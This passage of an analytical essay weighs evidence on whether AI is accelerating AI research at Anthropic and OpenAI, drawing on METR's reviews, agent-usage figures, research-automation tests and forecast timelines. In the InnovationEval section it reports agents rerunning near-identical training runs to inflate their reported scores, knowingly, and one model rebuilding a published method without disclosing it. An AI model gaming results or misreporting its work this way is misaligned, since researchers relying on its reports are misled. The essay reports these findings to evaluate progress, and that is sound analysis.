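Suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year, then jumped by an extra 6 when one unusually strong model arrived. It would grow by 16 points that year, 1.6 times the old rate, but by only 10 the next. If later models rise further and further above the old trend, a lasting change in the rate becomes the better explanation. Brinsa reports that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible to METR.

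Anthropic's published estimates rose in the same way. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR says its estimate of 1.9 is higher than 1.7 because it includes data from newer, unreleased models. An estimate that changes this much when a few models are added could also fall when the next few are added.

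When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was and account for some of the doubling. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide.

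### Chips, hiring or AI

METR was confident that buying more chips didn't explain the faster improvement in models, because the computing power used for training was growing no faster than before. That growth had already contributed to the earlier pace of improvement.

The effect of AI is harder to separate from that of other causes. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. It thinks AI's share had grown to about 80% by October 2026, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

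The interviews do suggest how AI could have this effect. In an interview that Brinsa describes, one researcher told METR that staff once skipped some experiments that needed a day or two of work per idea, but that with AI's help they now test many more ideas. Staff said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

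METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within 12 months. It found no significant limit in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. But it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its latest assessment.

According to METR, the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low if growth has sped up again very recently, if further automation adds to that growth, or because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the effects of AI in the real world. It could be too high if the team gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The last possibility is the most serious, because it would matter even if every recent score were correct.

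### What the redactions leave out

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether the report's findings depended on the removed material. The findings did depend on it, since Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Readers can follow the argument from benchmark scores, at least in outline. They can't check the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted, as Cotra notes. They also can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the main evidence on whether the pace will rise further.

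Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods that sped up Anthropic's research. It is weaker for hiding a figure like the share of progress due to AI, because a competitor couldn't learn much from it about how to repeat the speedup.

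Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit them together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, a situation METR itself calls less than ideal.

### Twelvefold by emoji

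Anthropic's staff give much larger numbers when asked how much AI helps them personally. In October 2026 they reported being about 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model as they would be without AI, up from their earlier answers.

| Model in use | Speed-up that Anthropic staff reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Median of 2, mean above 3 (heavy users) |
| Claude Mythos | 4 |
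| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 |
| Newest internal model, October 2026 | About 12 |

METR treated the latest figure as very weak evidence. It came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions and probably gave the question little thought. The answers also cover only each person's own work, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for chips to run it.

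Some people had already doubted the smaller figures for Opus 4.5. A forum post by wunan quotes a thread arguing that they were probably inflated, but that Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. One reply cited an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the fourfold figure were a true labour uplift, covering meetings and thinking as well as coding, it would justify expecting powerful AI much sooner. The post calls an uplift that large very unlikely.

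METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools at work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but increasing the value of the work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before. Someone who produces ten extra charts in the time one used to take is faster at making charts, but the tenth chart may not matter. The same respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. This is much slower growth than in Anthropic's polls.

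Output counts have a similar weakness. Anthropic called its eightfold rise in merged code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

### Research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic rated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision, as a less subjective measure than people's impressions. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the measure isn't independent of the systems it describes.

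A 26% share does not by itself produce a large speed-up. If that part of the work took people no time and the rest went at its old speed, they would finish everything 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger gain would have to come from the other 74%, where people still lead and AI assists.

The trend may matter more than the current level. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. The data fit more than one curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve, which many technologies follow as they spread, would be above 90% in February 2027. Progress could stall on either path if the remaining work is the kind that AI does badly.

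### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and wrote that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR considered the results weak evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

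METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR in other collaborations.

In its August report, Anthropic described a speed-up closer to twofold. It wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

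"Not yet twice" accurately describes 1.97, but it misleads readers about how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is set at twice the previous pace of progress.

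### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

By early November, Anthropic had stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought the company might have met it in July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had concluded from the report and the policy together that Anthropic had crossed it, though she was speaking only for herself.

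Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Anthropic's policy uses the company's best sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR used an average over 19 months. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was 25% faster than that average, METR's twofold figure becomes 1.6 when measured against the policy's baseline.

The policy also compares progress with what it would have been without AI, and Lifland and colleagues estimate AI's own contribution at 1.7 times. With the same 80% share, overall progress would have to be about 2.7 times the old rate for AI alone to have doubled the pace. That is near the top of METR's range.

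On those numbers, Anthropic can reasonably say that it hadn't quite observed a doubling due to AI. But its policy also counts a doubling it expects. If AI's share of the acceleration has been growing and nobody can find a bottleneck, it is hard to see why Anthropic wouldn't expect one, and in its own filing it comes close to saying that it does. Cotra's conclusion seems the more natural reading of the rule, although METR's uncertainty means the figure could be well below two.

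McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to its policy. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

### Agent-hours at OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed much more about how its staff use AI agents than about how fast its models are improving. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the total running time of its agents had been below the hours its people worked.

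Some readers took this as a threefold increase in research. Fortune reported that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each day that people work. OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, counting parallel agents and the helper agents they launch. A single agent running around the clock would add three agent-workdays a day even if all its work were discarded.

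Agent time isn't a progress multiplier, for several reasons. Much of it may be wasted or go to low-value tasks, since starting an extra agent takes a researcher little effort. People also have to check the results. As agents take over the easy parts of research, the parts they can't do take up more of everyone's time, and OpenAI expects those parts to become the important bottlenecks. The supply of chips also limits the number of experiments. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown significantly.

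Even so, there are signs that AI is helping researchers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. These changes are small, but they are hard to explain just by people running more agents.

OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November. By then, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. For someone who works five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per human workday. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

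### Success rates by task

The update's more useful numbers measure how often the agents succeed. OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The value of such a change depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends 45 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task from scratch if the agent has failed. With a 23% success rate, the researcher spends 3.1 hours on average, slightly more than without the agent. With a 46% success rate, the average is 2.4 hours, which is about 1.3 times as fast as working without the agent. That speedup is far smaller than the 11-fold rise in agent use.

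Success also varies widely by task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists several of OpenAI's estimates, and Infobae adds the one for launching training runs.

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
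| Writing software for running and serving models | 25% |

In the example above, the agent must succeed more than 25% of the time to save any time. Agents that monitor training well but write serving software badly will greatly speed up some people's work and barely speed up others', and the slower group may then hold up the faster one.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what its staff delegate. These changes could raise or lower the figures, because researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more suitable tasks and see more successes, while those who grow more ambitious will give them harder tasks and see fewer.

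The update also reports that documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research category. According to TechRadar, OpenAI attributes this to hiring and to existing staff moving into safety work. That is good news for the share of resources going to safety, but a company could achieve the whole increase without help from AI.

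### Where the ideas come from

OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. Staff who work on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the idea was his own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change.

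Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. Staff also complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close review. These are a few people's recollections, but the two months between models is a short time for AI's role in ideas to change at all. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

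In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a 2024 model and a mid-career human engineer as an assistant. OpenAI defines its High threshold for AI self-improvement by almost the same comparison, so judging by these 28 answers, the company has passed it.

### What researchers would give up

One of OpenAI's survey questions comes closer to measuring the agents' value. According to the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what their team would give up for three months to keep its coding agents. The median answers were 40% of the team's people or 30% of its computing power.

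Those answers imply a modest speed-up. In the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra used, losing 40% of labour slows research as much as losing 30% of computing power only if labour has a weight of about 0.41. Either loss cuts the pace of algorithmic progress by about 19%. Agents that exactly offset such a loss make algorithmic progress about 1.2 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of overall progress, models would improve about 1.1 times as fast.

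By the same reasoning, the agents are worth a labour uplift of about 1.7, far below the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. Some of the gap could reflect a real difference between the two companies, but the questions also differ. People asked what they would give up for the agents may think harder than people who only have to say how much faster they are. They may also refuse to trade away colleagues at any reasonable rate, which would understate the agents' value.

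OpenAI's version of the Epoch index also suggests only a modest acceleration. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the whole frontier since late 2024. This ratio is rough because the two indices aren't identical and the periods overlap. It is consistent with the survey, but both figures are so uncertain that their agreement is only weak evidence.

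### The sceptics after METR's report

The trend in Epoch's index had been the best evidence for people who doubted that AI was speeding up AI research. The index rose steadily by about 14 points a year through the summer of 2026, even as agent use grew sharply. In September, Ramez Naam used public data like these to argue that no intelligence explosion was visible, and he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

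METR's findings weaken this argument but don't refute it. Epoch scores models that outsiders can use, and METR found the clearest signs of acceleration in models that outsiders couldn't use. The public trend could therefore stay steady for at least a few months while progress inside the companies sped up. OpenAI's later figures on delegated tasks also show a clear improvement since March, although staff chose which tasks to delegate, so the figures don't come from a fixed test.

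The sceptics still have two good replies. First, one company can speed up without the frontier speeding up. If Anthropic had started seven points behind the leader and drawn level over a year in which the leader gained 14 points, it would have gained 21, which is 1.5 times the leader's pace. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together is consistent with catching up explaining part of Anthropic's gain. Second, Naam's central claim is about whether the loop can sustain itself, and a doubled pace doesn't show whether it can.

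Later releases will provide evidence about this disagreement, but slowly. If the frontier as a whole is now moving 1.4 times as fast as before, Epoch's index should rise by about 20 points a year instead of 14. After six months the gap would be only three points, about as much as a single strong or weak release could move the index.

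## Controlled tests of AI on research work

Nobody knows what the researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI would have achieved over the same months without AI. Outside researchers have run smaller tests that include a comparison, either with people doing the same work or with an answer the testers already knew. Each test covers only some of the steps between faster tasks and faster progress. Some measure how quickly people finish coding tasks, and others measure how well an AI chooses experiments or whether it can turn a research question into a useful result.

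### Developers with and without AI

METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks on code they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer than the others.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A 20% cut would be an uplift of 1.25, but taking 19% longer is an uplift of 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, the twelvefold uplift they reported would actually be about eightfold. But people using much better tools may misjudge their speed by more or less than the developers in the 2025 trial did.

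The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study which suggests that newer models speed developers up materially. It also explains that METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, expecting AI to make that work faster.

Developers' choices about which tasks to submit hide part of the speed-up. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, four of which take only 15 minutes with it. AI makes the developer 1.4 times as fast across all ten. If the developer withholds two of the four that benefit, the measured speed-up is only 1.2 times. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

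Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. A developer who takes two hours to finish three tasks in parallel seems slower on each task than one who needs 90 minutes per task without AI, but has done 4.5 hours of ordinary work in those two hours. METR is exploring other methods, such as automatically analysing the transcripts of coding agents, though a transcript doesn't record how long a person would have taken alone.

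Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only the first step, from better AI to faster coding. In Kwa's example, a researcher who codes eight times as fast is only about twice as productive over the whole week.

### Choosing better experiments

When chips limit how many experiments a company can run, AI can still speed up research by picking more informative ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this part of research taste separately from coding. The tested AI proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each attempt can use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours.

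Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same AI coder and the same budgets. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score, which the paper calls its compute multiplier, is the chip time the best expert used divided by the chip time the model needs to reach the same result.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.4. A model with that score would match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

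If all of a company's experiments became 2.3 times as efficient, the company would in effect have 2.3 times as much experiment compute. With Cotra's weights, that would make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast and overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. These estimates assume that the AI replaces choices made by people like those in the study, and that its advantage on one chip carries over to experiments on thousands of chips.

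Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

The two trends can occur together because results often improve slowly late in a project. A slightly better researcher might reach the expert's final score many hours sooner without ending up much above it. The faster trend matters more to a company that wants its usual improvements sooner, and the slower one to a company hoping for improvements its staff wouldn't have found.

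The tasks also give quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Models also don't need much originality to score well. Of 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify, none contained a component new to the published research. Most of the better ones combined known methods. Most of the human experts' submissions did too, and none of theirs contained a new component either.

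### From better experiments to self-sustaining progress

Jaffe and Sherburn use their results to ask when AI progress could sustain itself. They first compare the scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. At the newer rate, experiments become about 15% more productive with each point.

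Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining progress is also about 15% a point, but for research as a whole, and their 9% estimate left taste out. With taste included, the condition is roughly

E × 15.1% + A × γ > 15.4%

where E is the share of research spending that goes on experiments chosen by AI, and A is the share that goes on running AI researchers. The return to researcher quality, γ, is how much more research each dollar spent on AI researchers produces per point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 15% and 30%.

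If a company spends nothing on human researchers, the condition holds for almost any split between E and A once γ is above about 21%. If a third of the spending still goes to people, which is closer to how companies work now, the condition holds only in the upper half of the range for γ, and it fails completely if experiments take more than about 30% of the spending. The calculation assumes that γ doesn't already include the benefit of better-chosen experiments.

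Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model to forecast dates. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 assumed that taste doubles about every eight points on the index. With 4.6 points instead of eight, the chance that better taste alone makes progress keep accelerating rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

These dates assume that the trend since December 2025 continues for years, and that the parts of taste the test leaves out, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The confidence interval for the 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo had assumed.

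### Rediscovering a published method

An AI that chooses experiments well might still fail at a whole project, where it also has to come up with an idea and make it work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch test that covers all of these steps. Agents had to find a new training method that worked as well as one in a published paper they had never seen. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), teaches a model using its own earlier mistakes.

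Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. With about the same training time, it achieved only 15%, and it seems to have copied earlier methods to get there. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

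Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. This inflated the results they reported, and their transcripts show they knew it would. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. A researcher who used these agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

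Newer models did better, but probably only because they had seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and it still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. In this test, then, models had trouble both coming up with the idea and turning it into a working method.

Any test built on a published paper gets easier as models train on newer text. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) has this problem too, since it uses five published papers and withholds their methods from the agents.

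The 15% measures how much of one improvement the agent found, so it can't be converted into a research speed. Owen and Bye also compare the agents with a successful paper, not with a group of researchers who had the same time and chips, many of whom might have failed too.

### Two questions with unpublished answers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two papers that weren't yet public, so that it couldn't rely on memorised answers. One question was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of AI use and extra chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed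 the agent's papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

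The agents were much worse at deciding what to do next. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind would work, which its reviewer called "highly non-scientific". Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, though they had more than half of their AI budget left and could have started again.

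Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model. The model used its whole budget in just over two days and still produced a weak paper, mostly for the same reasons as before.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the reviewers' main complaints, such as tiny hand-picked data sets and conclusions that didn't follow, don't depend much on which approach a reader prefers.

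The study tests whether people can hand over a whole project to an agent, which is a harder test than whether an agent can help with one. A researcher who checks an agent's direction every few hours could still benefit from its engineering work, but the number of projects would still depend on how many people can supervise them.

### How Google's system can beat published papers

Two months later, Google reported a very different result in *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Its system of AI agents improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. The system took about two and a half days and $3,765 per paper on average. Nam and colleagues call this significantly faster than human researchers, but they didn't time anyone doing the same work.

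The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few very large gains raised the average. Both figures leave out the 21 failures. Counting each failure as no improvement would lower the average to about 20% and the median to below 7.7%.

The tests give their agents different starting points and judge them in different ways.

| Study | What the AI starts with | What the testers compare it with | Result |
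|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A task with a clear score, and an AI coder | The best human attempt | Matches it with 2.3 times less chip time |
| Owen and Bye | An older method, with the newer one withheld | The newer published method | 15% of its improvement |
| Kirgis and colleagues | An open question | The original authors' standards | Both papers rejected |
| Nam and colleagues | A published method and its code | The published results | Better on 86 of 107 problems |

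ScientistTwo starts with a working method, the code to run it and benchmarks that show whether a change helps, whereas InnovationEval withholds the invention. Trying many small changes is a good strategy in ScientistTwo's position, and Nam and colleagues write that future work should go beyond "local algorithmic refinements". Kirgis's agents had no benchmark score, so they had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

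ScientistTwo's papers also had more lenient reviewers. The system revised its drafts using comments from one AI reviewer, and Nam and colleagues then tested them with another, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which would have accepted 72% of them. Kirgis and colleagues found the same tool the most lenient of their AI reviewers. It recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts went on to reject. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of ScientistTwo's papers about equal to human-written ones, which is better evidence, but Kirgis's reviewers had spent months on the exact question they were judging.

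The software around the model may explain part of the difference, since both systems relied on Opus 4.8 for much of the work. ScientistTwo generates many ideas, tests them using few resources, drops the failures and goes back to improve the idea if its internal reviewer finds the paper too weak. Kirgis's agents could have started again but rarely did. Some of their failures may therefore be fixable without a better model.

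Some of ScientistTwo's gains may also be due to luck. It tries several ideas on the full benchmark and keeps the best, which favours lucky results in the same way as InnovationEval's repeated runs. An audit reproduced the reported scores for all 49 papers it covered, so the system didn't invent them, but reproducing a score doesn't correct for picking the best of several attempts.

ScientistTwo can also build on its own results. On one problem it beat the published method by 10.9%, then improved its own method by 9.6% and again by 8.2%, for a total gain of about 32% over the published method. The gains shrank, as one would expect if ideas get harder to find, but three steps on one problem are little evidence of a trend.

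### What no test measures yet

AI companies do much more than these tests cover. Epoch AI has listed over 60 tasks involved in developing AI, in six categories, and rated how far current AI can automate each. The tests in this section involve coding, designing experiments and carrying out single projects. None covers how a team chooses between projects that compete for the same chips or coordinates a training run that lasts for months.

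To measure how much AI speeds up a whole research programme, a company would have to compare similar teams with and without AI for a year or more. METR's difficulties suggest that many researchers would refuse to join the team without AI, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to slow down half its staff. The teams would also affect each other. If the team with AI ran more experiments and took chips that the other team was waiting for, the comparison would overstate the benefit of AI.

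Conceptual alignment research is even harder to test, because it has no benchmark and no result to rediscover. Jaffe and Sherburn mention TASTE, an Anthropic test of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It scores models by how well they agree with experts rather than by how the research turned out, so a model could do well by sharing the experts' mistakes.

Kirgis's method could work for conceptual questions, because it needs only an unpublished answer and authors willing to judge the AI's attempt. But authors' bias toward their own answers would be a bigger problem there, since often no experiment could show that they were wrong. Measuring the speedup would also require estimating how long people would have taken to reach an equally good answer.

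## Whether the numbers fit each other and their authors' dates

Nobody has yet measured how much AI speeds up a whole research programme, so most of the claims can't be checked against results. They can still be compared with each other and with the dates their authors have given.

| Claim | Unit | Starts | Speed-up | Lasts | Implied output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, biology and medicine | Compression claim | When powerful AI arrives | 10 (his ranges allow 5 to 20) | 5 to 10 years | 50 to 100 years of progress |
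| MacAskill and Moorhouse, all technology | Compression claim | After AI matches human research effort | 10 | 10 years | 100 years of progress |
| OpenAI, all science | Compression claim | Not stated | 5 | 5 years | 25 years of progress |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, coder to superintelligence | Progress multiplier | March 2027 | 5, rising to 2,000 | About 10 months | 118 years of algorithmic progress |
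| Davidson, automated AI research | Progress multiplier | When AI can do all AI research | 10 | 1 year | 10 years of algorithmic progress |
| Anthropic's staff, about themselves | Labour uplift | October 2026 | 12 | Not stated | About 3.5 years of algorithmic progress a year, on Cotra's weights |
| METR, Anthropic's models | Overall progress | October 2025 | 2 (1.3 to 3) | A year so far | 2 years of progress |
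| Anthropic's threshold | Overall progress | When observed or expected | 2 | 1 year | 2 years of progress |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Overall progress | When observed | 5 | Several months | 15 to 30 months of progress, if it lasts 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI's Superalignment goal | None | July 2023 | Not stated | 4 years | A way to control superintelligence |
| Forum guess, 300 researchers for 500 years | Required speed of alignment research | A critical point | 167 to 500 | 1 to 3 years | 500 years of alignment work |
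| Forum participant, up to the handover to AI | Speed of alignment research | Late 2025 | 1.9 on average | 5 years | 9.5 years of alignment work |

Amodei expects about a century of biological progress in ten years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect slightly more than a century of algorithmic progress in ten months. Both could be right despite the gap, because algorithms can be tested as fast as chips allow and drugs can't. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up for science falls within Amodei's range.

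Dates are a harder test, because a plan either leaves enough time for the work or doesn't.

### OpenAI's two dates

In July 2023, OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years, until July 2027. The company now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under the 2023 plan, an automated researcher was supposed to do most of the alignment work, so it had to be ready early. If the two dates belonged to one plan, the researcher would arrive eight months after that work was due, however much it could speed up research.

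The two dates reflect a change of plan rather than a contradiction, since OpenAI dropped the four-year goal in May 2024 and Altman first gave the March 2028 date in October 2025. They still show how far expectations moved. If the automated researcher had needed even one year to solve the problem, OpenAI would have had to build it by July 2026, 20 months before the new date.

The dates are compatible if an AI that only does alignment research comes before a general AI researcher, which might happen because it could be easier to build. As some evidence for this, Anthropic's agents beat the proposals of paid safety researchers on seven well-defined alignment problems in August 2026. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement in November, which would mean it helps researchers about as much as a good mid-career engineer.

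But suppose OpenAI had a working alignment researcher on 1 January 2027. Ten years of remaining work would have to fit into six months, a 20-fold speed-up. OpenAI's staff were asked what they would trade for their agents, and their answers imply that the agents make algorithmic progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

OpenAI's best defence is that the deadline that matters is the arrival of superintelligence, which the company thought in 2023 could happen within the decade. If it arrived at the end of 2029, an automated researcher delivered in March 2028 would have 21 months to do ten years of work, which would require an average speed-up of almost six.

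The weakness of this defence is that a general AI researcher also speeds up capabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland's middle estimates put superintelligence less than six months after a superhuman AI researcher. Fitting ten years of alignment work into that gap would require a speed-up of about 22 times. OpenAI has published a date for the researcher but no estimate of how much time it would have for this work.

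### AI 2027 and its authors' medians

The *AI 2027* story has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027. These weren't its authors' median forecasts. In *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement to the story, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave median dates of 2030 and 2028 respectively for the superhuman coder, and three forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2033. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

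Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because it would be "annoying to change". A forecaster's most likely year can come before the median. For example, someone who gives 10% to 2026, 25% to 2027 and 18% to 2028, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, has a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2028.

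The post suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move that fast or faster. The story's dates are therefore consistent with the authors' medians, but a reader who saw only the title and the month-by-month narrative could easily have mistaken the dates for a central forecast.

The story also moves faster than its accompanying takeoff forecast. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, the forecast's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, 13 months later, while the story takes nine months. The median times for the individual steps add up to ten months, so no step in the story takes much longer than expected.

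The authors' own dates have since moved in both directions.

| When stated | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
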